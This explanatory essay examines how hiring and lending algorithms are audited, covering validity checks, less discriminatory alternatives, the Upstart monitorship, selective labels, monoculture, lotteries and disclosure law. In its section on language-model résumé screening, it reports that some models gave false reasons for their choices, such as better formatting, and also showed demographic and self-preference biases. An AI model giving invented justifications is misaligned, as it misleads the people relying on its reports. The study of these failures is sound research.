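An auditor who varies the career gap can prove that the deduction for it makes applicants lose their places. The employer can reply that people with long gaps do the job worse. Checking that claim requires measuring the tool's validity, the degree to which its score predicts the outcome it is meant to predict, with and without the deduction.

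### Choosing an outcome

The invented employer wants its score to predict managers' ratings. If its managers distrust people with career gaps, they may rate those people lower for the same work, and the deduction for gaps will look valid. Past hiring decisions are an even worse measure, because a model that predicts them perfectly repeats whatever the recruiters did. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reject both measures because the people who make these ratings and decisions can be wrong or biased.

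Error counts, sales and length of stay depend less on opinion than ratings do, although a bad manager can affect those too. The employer can compare them with the ratings. If staff with long gaps make no more errors than their colleagues but get lower ratings, the problem is probably with the ratings.

Lenders have better data, but they still have to choose what to predict. Upstart, a US lending platform, predicts both default and early repayment, because early repayment cuts the interest investors earn. A borrower who is certain to repay could therefore get a worse score for being likely to repay early.

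### Validity overall and by group

The employer can then check whether people with higher scores do better at the job, first for everyone and then within each group. It has no outcomes for the people it rejected, which limits what it can learn.

A score may predict less accurately for one group, which lenders call differential validity, or it may consistently underrate that group. For example, if 70% of group A staff who scored 85 do well, compared with 80% of group B staff with the same score, the tool underrates group B.

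Upstart tests whether its model overestimates the default risk of a protected group. A model can pass this test and still produce a large gap in approvals, so Upstart also looks for less harmful alternatives when the gap is large.

### How well language models judge résumés

Castleman and colleagues tested nine language models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. Like Roy and colleagues, they removed or added up to three qualifications, but they worked from 186 real job descriptions.

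When the résumés differed by three qualifications, most models picked the better candidate at least 95% of the time. When they differed by one, Claude Sonnet 4 did so about 90% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B only 47%. Llama's score is low partly because the models could decline to choose, which the researchers counted as an error. For most models, declining to choose accounted for over 80% of errors. On real résumés from Reddit, the models' accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average.

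The models did worse when the candidates were equally qualified and the right answer was to decline to choose. Some gave false reasons for a choice, such as better formatting. When details such as awards revealed the candidates' race and sex, the models wrongly selected white men 14% of the time and other candidates 24% of the time.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and larger, newer models generally did better, so current ones may make fewer mistakes. The bigger limitation is that the test treats the job description as correct. It measures whether a model can tell who meets the requirements, so a model with a perfect score could still screen applicants on a pointless requirement.

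*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) found that models with more valid scores did not necessarily score a résumé more consistently when only its presentation changed. Only two of the six small open models tested clearly beat both of the keyword-matching methods used for comparison.

### Taking the deduction out

If the invented employer drops the gap deduction, about 126 of its places go to people with long gaps instead of people without them. What the employer gives up depends on how well the people who gain places would do the job compared with the people who lose them. Here are two possibilities, assuming the employer has found a way to learn this.

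| | With the deduction | Without it, small loss | Without it, large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced from A and B | 690 and 310 | 620 and 380 | 620 and 380 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Would do the job well, of the 1,000 who advance | 700 | 695 | 660 |
| Would do the job well, of the 126 whose places are at stake | 76 | 71 | 36 |

If the loss is small, the employer should drop the deduction. A loss of five people in 1,000 is less than the variation the employer should expect from one intake to the next. Recruiters can also catch some of the weaker candidates at interview. Under the federal guidelines on hiring tests, an employer choosing between two "substantially equally valid" procedures should use the one with less adverse impact.

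The decision is harder if the loss is large. The overall figure falls by only four percentage points because the deduction affects few places, but among those places the share of people who would do well falls from 60% to 29%. The employer should first check that its outcome measure isn't biased against people with gaps, and then ask why gaps predict poor work. If it's because skills go out of date, a short skills test would probably predict better than the gap does, and would let many of the 36 capable people through.

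If nothing else works nearly as well, the employer has a reasonable case for keeping the deduction, though most of the harm would fall on group B. The case is weaker if the employer accepts similar losses elsewhere, for example by using a cheaper test that it knows is less accurate.

### Why equally accurate models treat groups differently

The simplest way to search for a less harmful alternative is to remove one criterion. With a trained model, a developer can compare hundreds of versions, because many models can be about equally accurate while making different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

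One model can select far fewer people from group B than another that is equally accurate. For example, both might misclassify 200 of 1,000 applicants, but the first rejects 100 capable people from group B, while the second's errors are spread evenly across groups.

Developers produce such variants all the time by changing the features, how they fill in missing data, or the training settings. They usually keep the most accurate version without checking how the others treat different groups. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists. They argue that companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for it, because companies have the data and already compare models.

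They also say the improvement may be small because a very accurate model makes few mistakes to redistribute, nobody knows in advance which changes will help most, and searching costs money.

### What counts as a less discriminatory algorithm

A less discriminatory alternative is a different criterion or model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, say that a predictive model doesn't qualify just because it gets better results on existing data. They prove that there is always a rule with perfect accuracy on one set of past applicants and zero disparity on another, though it would be useless for new applicants. The rule memorises the good applicants in the first set and accepts everyone in the second.

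Their definition therefore requires that the alternative can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on new people and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. A court would have to judge this partly from the model's complexity, since simpler models tend to lose less accuracy on new data.

They also examine the claim that accuracy and equal selection rates conflict. They measure a model's usefulness as U = TPR − λ·FPR, where TPR is the share of good applicants it accepts, FPR is the share of bad ones it accepts, and λ is the weight on the second kind of mistake. A rule that is at least as useful and has no disparity exists whenever the current model's U is no higher than

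U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad applicants, and BR is the share of good applicants in each group, which is higher in group 1.

Suppose 40% of the invented employer's applicants from group A would do the job well, and 35% of those from group B. That makes 3,800 good applicants and 6,200 bad ones. With λ = 1, U* is about 0.97. A tool that accepted 90% of good applicants and 10% of bad ones would have a U of only 0.80, so the employer couldn't claim that the disparity was mathematically unavoidable. These figures assume a pass mark. If the employer instead had a fixed 1,000 places, there would be even less conflict, because a perfect tool could pick 600 good applicants from A and 400 from B.

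The theorem is less helpful than it sounds because it assumes that every applicant's future outcome is known. A real model may be unable to learn the better rule from a résumé.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that determining whether an alternative exists is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every case. But they show that a company with full information could efficiently get close to the best alternative. Difficulty is therefore a reasonable excuse for missing a tiny improvement, but a weaker one for missing a large one.

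The researchers trained thousands of models on each of two public datasets, repeatedly picked the one with the smallest disparity from up to 100 candidates, and tested it on new data. On the larger dataset, of income data, this cut the gap in selection rates by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the method. Usefulness rose for one type of model and fell for another. On a small credit dataset that had little disparity to begin with, the search did not significantly reduce it.

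The chosen model often didn't have the smallest disparity on new data. The researchers therefore warn against punishing a company just because it rejected a model that turned out to be fairer.

Others define the problem differently. According to Laufer and colleagues, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun limit both kinds of mistake and use an optimisation program to find alternatives among simple linear models. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group, and develops a statistical test of whether one exists. This requirement would prevent a company from narrowing the gap by judging one group less accurately.

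### How lenders search

US lenders have the most practice at this. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. These teams typically rate a model's risk, then check its inputs for protected characteristics and proxies for them. Some sort the inputs into red, yellow and green lists. The riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, also get a disparate impact review.

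Lenders differ widely in how they search for alternatives and how much accuracy they will give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three common standards. The alternative's accuracy may have to be within one or two percentage points of the current model's, fall within the current model's margin of error, or beat that of an earlier version the lender used. The last standard seems hard to dispute, since the lender once thought the earlier version was good enough.

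The interviewees mostly credited these practices to regulators who inspect lenders routinely, without waiting for a complaint. Employers face almost nothing similar.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart launched its lending platform in 2014, and its model uses information about borrowers' education. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more for loans than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but that December it made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model.

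In November 2021 the monitor of Upstart's lending model reported that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', the threshold below which it searches for less harmful models. It found no evidence that individual inputs were close proxies for race. It then tried many combinations of inputs and training settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of the resulting models.

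| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Effect on approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | Larger gains, with every group at 0.90 or above |
| Loans accepted by borrowers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Predicting default | About the same | Misses more defaulters, wrongly flags fewer good borrowers |

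The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. It thought the case for Model 4 was weaker, partly because using it would mean lending to more people who would default. The profit estimates are rough because they depend on Upstart's existing model being exactly right, and the monitor's analysis suggested that the existing model overestimates defaults.

The search came too late to change the model it examined, because Upstart had already replaced it. Outside audits will often come too late if companies update their models every few months.

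The monitor and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy Upstart should give up. The monitor estimated that the existing model's average error could easily vary by 10 points from one set of borrowers to another, and argued that an alternative within that range would serve Upstart's business about as well. Upstart preferred to test both models on the same borrowers and measure the difference directly. It said its business depends on accuracy because investors can take their money elsewhere.

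Upstart is right that a small difference between two models tested on the same borrowers can be real even when each model's own error varies a lot, because much of the chance variation affects both models alike. The monitor replied that a real difference may still be too small to matter. In one test, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This result is only suggestive, because some information from the later period had leaked into the choice of inputs.

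But the monitor's range doesn't directly measure what matters to the business either, and it shrinks as the tester runs more trials. The monitor calculated that Upstart's own procedure would reduce it to about 5 points, which Model 2 only just meets. A limit stated in lost profit or extra defaults would be easier to defend, although the parties would still have to agree on the number.

Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), says that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search for less harmful alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio falls below 0.90. The monitor warned that if an alternative must exactly match the current model's accuracy, lenders will rarely adopt one and testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart says its own method can substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor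 did not validate that claim.

### Comparing the tool with people

An employer may defend an imperfect tool by saying that its recruiters were worse. It can test this claim by randomly assigning applicants to the old process or the new one. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, did this with interviews at a recruitment firm filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

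Applicants interviewed by the AI got job offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by people. They were also 17% more likely to get a job and still be in it a month later. In *Voice AI in Firms*, a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found no decline in the productivity of the people hired. In a survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

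The researchers attribute the gains to more consistent interviews, which gathered more useful information. But the AI had technical difficulties in 7% of cases, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to it. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

This is good evidence that AI can conduct interviews, but weaker evidence for AI screening, because human recruiters made every hiring decision. The recruiters also scored their own interviews in the human group, but in the AI group they reviewed interviews they hadn't conducted. That difference may explain part of the increase in offers.

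Even if a tool did better than people, that wouldn't justify every criterion in it. Suppose the invented employer's recruiters, reading all 10,000 applications, would advance 660 people from A and 340 from B, a ratio of 0.77. The tool does worse than the recruiters when it applies the gap deduction and better when it doesn't. So the employer should compare its recruiters with both its current version of the tool and the best version it can find.

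### Is narrowing the gap itself discrimination?

Critics say that choosing a model because it advances more people from group B is itself disparate treatment. Dropping the gap deduction moves a net 70 places from group A to group B, and the people who lose those places may feel they lost them because of their group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam because of the racial makeup of those who passed.

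Whether narrowing the difference between groups counts as disparate treatment depends on how the employer does it. Adding points for belonging to group B clearly would. Dropping the deduction applies the same rule to everyone, and the 150 applicants from group A with long gaps also benefit. Similarly, in the searches that Laufer and colleagues tested, the models don't use the protected characteristic to make decisions, and the developer looks at results by group only when choosing among finished models. It would also be odd if employers were legally expected to prefer the less discriminatory of two equally valid tests but forbidden to compare the results.

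The reply is stronger if the employer searches for less harmful criteria before launch. The New Haven firefighters had already taken the exam, and the court said that employers may consider how to make a test fair before they give it. The reply is also stronger when accuracy barely falls, because the employer can then defend the new model on its merits.

Some methods, such as one Upstart now uses, are harder to defend. A second model detects disparities during training and pushes the first to reduce them, so the first might end up relying on a feature mainly because it reveals an applicant's group. Castleman and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove bias explain why some language models prefer Black and female candidates to equally qualified white men. An employer that adjusts a model to narrow a gap should therefore run a name-swap test on the new version before using it.

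## Checking the people the system rejected

The hypothetical employer can't tell from its own records how well people with long career gaps would do the job, because it hires so few of them. It advances only 14 of the 1,400 applicants with such a gap, and if it hires a tenth of the people it advances, only one or two of those 14 will get the job.

This is the selective labels problem, and it means that no check on the people the employer has hired can discredit the deduction. The 14 who got through passed despite losing points, so they must be unusually strong in other ways, and a manager who likes the deduction can say that it selected the right people.

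Lenders have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research finding that testing credit models on approved applicants gives misleading estimates of how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants.

### How retraining repeats the rule

Suppose the employer retrains its tool every year. The effect on the deduction depends on how it treats the people it turned away.

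An employer could train a new model to tell its staff from random applicants, much as pymetrics does. About 14% of applicants have a long employment gap, but only 1.4% of those who advance do, so the new model will score applicants with long gaps lower.

It could also count everyone it rejected as a failure, which *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes as a common shortcut. Then 1,386 of the 1,400 would count as failures because they were rejected, and the deduction would look 99% accurate.

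The employer could also train the model only on people whose work it has seen. If only one or two of them had employment gaps, whatever the model learns about gaps is mostly luck. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) points out that this approach can even reverse a bias. If a manager holds one group to a higher standard, the few hired from that group are better than average, and a model trained on them rates the group more highly. This might eventually help applicants with gaps, but only if the employer hires enough of them for the model to learn from.

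### Letting some of them in

The most direct remedy is to accept some people whom the system would reject. About 126 applicants with long gaps miss out only because of the deduction. The invented employer could pick 100 of them at random and give them 100 of its 1,000 places. Since it will hire few of them, it also needs an early measure of success, such as a work test for everyone who advances. Suppose 55 of the 100 pass. The margin of error is

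1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.098

or about ten points either way, so the true success rate is probably between 45% and 65%.

The employer should compare this with the people who would otherwise have had those places, who were also close to the cutoff. In the earlier example, about 60% of them would do the job well, compared with 70% of everyone who advances, so using the 70% figure would make the deduction look better than it is.

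Assuming the test measures good work, the trial rules out the large loss considered earlier, in which only 29% of the people with gaps would do well, but it can't distinguish a small loss from none. To cut the margin of error to five points, the employer would need about 380 people, or nearly four rounds of hiring. If it relied on how its hires performed instead of the test, it would have about ten results and a margin of 31 points.

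The employer loses about five good candidates in the trial if the 55% figure is right, and about 31 if the true figure is 29%. The trial also harms the 100 people who lose their places, who probably never find out.

Experiments are more expensive in lending. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans of $5,000 to people it would normally refuse, and 20 of them default instead of the usual five. If it loses $3,000 on each default, the extra 15 cost it $45,000. It also finds 80 good customers it would have refused, who may be worth the loss. But the 20 who default have a debt they can't pay and a damaged credit record, which may make other lenders refuse them. A lender should therefore start with small loans to people just below the cutoff. A landlord can't easily run such a small trial, because a tenancy that fails may end in eviction.

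### Evidence from other decisions

If an employer assigns applicants at random to recruiters who differ in strictness, the lenient ones will pass some people whom the strict ones would have rejected, and the employer may already have records of how those people did. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) analyzes what such differences can and can't reveal. They reveal nothing about people whom every recruiter would reject. Software that applies one cutoff to everybody removes the differences, so an employer that automates has good reason to keep records of its recruiters' past decisions.

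Outside records are another source of evidence. A refused borrower may get a loan elsewhere, and a credit report may show whether they repaid it. An employer could look up rejected applicants' later careers, but the people it finds in good jobs are the ones another employer chose, and tracking rejected applicants raises privacy questions.

Some lenders estimate the missing outcomes instead. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this practice, called reject inference, which uses the results of accepted applicants to estimate those of refused applicants. This is reasonable when the two groups' characteristics overlap a lot. The invented employer would have to estimate outcomes for 1,386 rejected applicants from the 14 it accepted.

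### Rewarding a model for trying unfamiliar candidates

A screening model can also do its own exploring. An ordinary model ranks applicants by their predicted chance of success. An upper confidence bound model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of success + α × uncertainty

The weight α sets how much the model explores. Of two applicants with the same prediction, the model ranks higher the one whose features are less common in its data. In a simple version, uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of similar people in the data, so going from 14 people with long gaps to 114 would cut their bonus by about two-thirds. If they did badly, the model would soon stop selecting them.

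Li and colleagues tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone. The researchers trained an ordinary model and one that explores on applications from 2016 and 2017, then simulated which applicants each would have selected for an interview from January 2018 to April 2019.

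| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those selected whom the company would hire | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

The ordinary model also retrained on new results after every 100 applicants, so fresh data alone didn't lead it to select unfamiliar people. The exploring model's hiring rate was about five points lower than the ordinary model's, but it still did far better than the recruiters.

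The study has a selective labels problem of its own, because many of the people the models chose were never interviewed. The researchers estimated how those people would have done from similar applicants who were interviewed. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters were spotting weak candidates in ways the data didn't record. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check this by comparing lenient recruiters with strict ones. A fairly lenient recruiter passed 50% more people than a fairly strict one, yet the strict recruiters' picks were no more likely to get hired. So the recruiters probably didn't have much useful information that the models lacked.

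The study's bigger weakness is that its models predicted whom the company would hire, which depends on its managers' tastes. The researchers had performance ratings for only a few people. The study was also a simulation, in which the models could learn only from people the recruiters had interviewed.

The main version of the exploring model also raises a legal question because its inputs included race, ethnicity and gender. A version without these inputs still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. The invented employer could likewise explore people with long gaps without using group membership.

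### When many institutions share one system

Leniency and outside records help only if somebody accepted the person. When institutions share a system, they may all reject the same people, who are then missing from every institution's data. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

Sharing a screening tool can also make hiring worse overall, even if the tool is the most accurate one available. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which set out the theory of algorithmic monoculture, the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, using either their own method or a somewhat more accurate shared one. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared tool whatever the other does,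 yet the two people they hire are worse on average than if both had used their own methods. This is because a second firm using its own method may spot a good candidate whom the first overlooked, while firms sharing a tool overlook the same person.

This loss is probably modest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* notes that firms can profit by looking for good people whom a shared tool misses. It cites a result that total welfare is at least half of the best possible when firms choose their tools freely. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also reports no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. In the first paper's simulations, firms with separate information learned more about candidates than firms with one shared view, but firms that pooled all their information made the best hires. A shared tool is therefore most worrying when it uses only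 a narrow set of evidence.

These results concern the average quality of hires, but applicants have more reason to care about being rejected everywhere. Jain, Creel and Wilson cite work by Toups and others on systems that make mistakes about the same people. The best evidence from real hiring comes from the vendor pymetrics, where Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none. If the four decisions were independent, the vendor's average rejection rate of 41.8% would lead to only about 3% of these applicants being rejected every time.

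Some of that excess may be deserved, because good screeners should agree about weak candidates. The researchers couldn't rule this out, because they had no measure of applicants' quality. They found no such excess in the experiment by Kline and colleagues, where each company screened in its own way. But Kline's team had made its fake applicants about equally appealing, which gave employers less to agree on, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks that shared algorithms caused the excess.

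When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant passed 52. Applicants had sent an average of 1.24 applications, but they would need to send about 25 to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with ten if the models' decisions were unrelated.

### Is it worse to be rejected everywhere?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that it is wrong for the same people to lose every opportunity, even if they share no race, sex or other protected characteristic. In later work, Creel adds that people shut out this way could reasonably object to the whole system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer of them.

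*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* replies that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share a tool. Even when employers use different tools, a person who comes second on every list may get no offers.

That reply answers the claim that sharing causes unemployment, but it works less well when the shared tool contains a harmful criterion. If every employer in a city used the career-gap deduction, people with gaps would lose points at all of them, and no employer would have the evidence to correct it. The *Critics* paper accepts that sharing is more likely to shut out a whole group when the available tools are extremely biased. It also argues that a single tool is easier to inspect and fix, which is true if somebody has access to it and a reason to look.

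### Language models and their shared preferences

Employers that use different language models can still have this problem, because the models agree with one another far more than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated and 75% if they had been identical.

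Part of this agreement comes from post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after this stage. Each model repeatedly chose between two candidates for a job in one of 76 occupations. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%.

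Much of the increase seems to reflect better judgment, since post-trained models gave more weight to how well a candidate's skills and experience matched the job. But they also became less favourable to older candidates, by 3.6 percentage points on average, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35. New York's bias audits would miss this because they don't cover age. The models were fairly small and were given short profiles instead of full résumés, so the size of the effect in real products is uncertain.

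No single employer can detect this kind of bias from its own results. Bone and colleagues suggest that regulators give different firms' systems the same test and measure how much their biases overlap.

Language models also tend to prefer résumés they wrote. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI was common, had several models write their own versions, and asked the models to judge the results. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The disadvantage for people who wrote their own was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Preferences between different models' versions were less consistent.

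The tests used models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may behave differently. If the preference for machine-written résumés persists, it is a criterion that nobody chose and that probably has little to do with the job. A name-swap test can't find it, because both applications contain the same text. Selective labels would also make it harder to detect from job performance, since the employer would hire fewer people who write their own résumés. Xu and colleagues reduced the preference by 17–63% by telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or by having it vote alongside smaller models.

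### Sharing out places partly by lottery

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose deliberately using chance to decide who gets a scarce resource. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have a claim to something scarce, based on merit or need, and that a slightly weaker claim shouldn't count for nothing. A lottery weighted by the strength of claims gives everyone with a claim some chance. They add that scores are uncertain, so ranking people strictly by score treats small errors as real differences.

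A full lottery would sometimes reject the best applicant, so they suggest a partial one. The invented employer would give 500 places to its top 500 applicants and draw the other 500 from the next 1,000. In one of their simulations, with a quarter of applicants succeeding, a partial lottery lowered expected results by about 2%. With three or more decision-makers, it reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%. They also tested it on Swiss data, predicting who would stay unemployed for at least a year and so most needed help. The lottery made the selection only 0.8% less accurate.

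The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could give a medicine to someone who barely needs it over someone who will die without it. The partial lottery mostly answers this, because it leaves out the strongest and weakest claims. A harder objection, from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, is that Broome offers little argument for giving weaker claims a chance, and fairness may simply require giving the job to the best candidate. Even if the ideal were a 90% chance for one person and 10% for another, giving the job to the first would be closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

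The case for a lottery is strongest close to the cutoff, where the employer has little idea which applicants are better. A lottery also produces useful evidence there, because chance decides who gets in and the employer can later compare people with slightly different scores.

But a lottery doesn't remove a harmful criterion. In the earlier example, the deduction lowered a qualified applicant's score from 85 to 70, below the cutoff of about 80, so she would probably fall outside the 1,000 people in the draw. To include her, the employer would have to run the lottery on scores without the deduction or, as in the trial, reserve some places for people with gaps.

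Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials from the use of lotteries, because each defendant should get a judgment on their own case and isn't competing with anyone. The same reasoning seems to rule out lotteries for asylum claims, though a country could reasonably use one to share out a limited number of work visas.

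## Explaining a refusal to the person refused

The woman with the fourteen-month career gap knows what she was doing in those months and whether the software read her dates correctly, which no auditor of the invented employer's tool can look up. But she can only point out a mistake if somebody tells her what counted against her, and the employer's rejection email gives no reasons. In the US, lenders have to give reasons but employers generally don't. European law gives people a broader right to an explanation, though it depends on how automated the decision was.

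### What US lenders have to disclose

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. The reasons must be specific, so citing internal standards or a failing score isn't enough. But according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

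Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders must name the factors they actually scored, even if an applicant wouldn't see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with repayment. This requirement is probably the part of the rule most likely to expose an absurd criterion, because anyone who reads the notice can ask why the lender considered it.

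Two CFPB circulars applied the rule to complex models. In the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must give applicants the same specific reasons as any other lender, and can't be excused because nobody understands the model. In the second, the CFPB (2023) warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on the bureau's sample form when it isn't the real one. For example, if an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" probably wouldn't satisfy the rule.

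The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The statutes, regulations and official interpretations didn't change, as NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, points out, so a lender that gives a false reason still breaks the rule. But the bureau is less likely to pursue that lender, because it has decided not to enforce or rely on the withdrawn guidance, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from the same regulation also seems to have left the notice duty in place, since Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists no change to it.

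*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade article, reports that the bureau restated the duty in a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026. CFPB's *Recent updates* does not list such a circular, and the article's description closely matches Circular 2022-03, so this may be a mix-up.

### Disputing the data

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when a decision relies on a consumer report, meaning information about a person that an outside company compiles for purposes such as lending, renting or hiring. Whoever refuses the applicant must give them a notice naming the company that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the company generally has 30 days to investigate. But the notice must include a statement that the reporting company didn't make the decision and can't give the reasons for it, as RegAlert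 sets out.

In hiring, the employer must send the applicant a copy of the report before refusing them and a second notice afterwards, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) describes. The first step is unusually valuable because it comes while the employer can still change its mind.

The rights of a borrower refused over their rental history depend on how the lender obtained the record, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Like Colorado's right of correction, the right to dispute covers only accuracy, so it doesn't help someone whose record correctly shows a gap.

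### The Eightfold suit

Job applicants are now trying to extend the FCRA to screening scores. Eightfold sells software that scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. Its customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). On 20 January 2026, two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in California. In the *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint*, they allege that the company secretly collects data on applicants and that its scores are consumer reports. If the scores are consumer reports, applicants should have had notice, access to their reports and a chance to correct them.

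The plaintiffs don't have to prove that the scores are biased, and nobody has shown in this case that they are. According to the National Law Review, damages run from $100 to $1,000 per willful violation. With one such violation per applicant, total damages for a pool the size of the invented employer's would be between $1 million and $10 million.

Eightfold argues that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use, as MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reported in April. The outcome may therefore depend heavily on where the data comes from. The plaintiffs allege that the platform combines résumés with public professional information, employers' data and proprietary datasets, according to TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). Eightfold says it uses only data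 that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. In 2024 the CFPB issued a circular that would have helped the plaintiffs, saying that the FCRA could cover algorithmic hiring scores, but it withdrew that one in May 2025 too.

The case has moved to a federal court in northern California, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). It appears to be undecided, since *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still listed it as a pending test case in October. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, and a judge who found none would normally send the case back to state court. California's appeal courts disagree about whether FCRA plaintiffs need such an injury in state court (Fliegel and Simons, *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement*, 2026).

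If the plaintiffs win, applicants should be able to see and correct more of the data behind their scores, but they still might not learn how the software weighs it.

### Europe's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles anyone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

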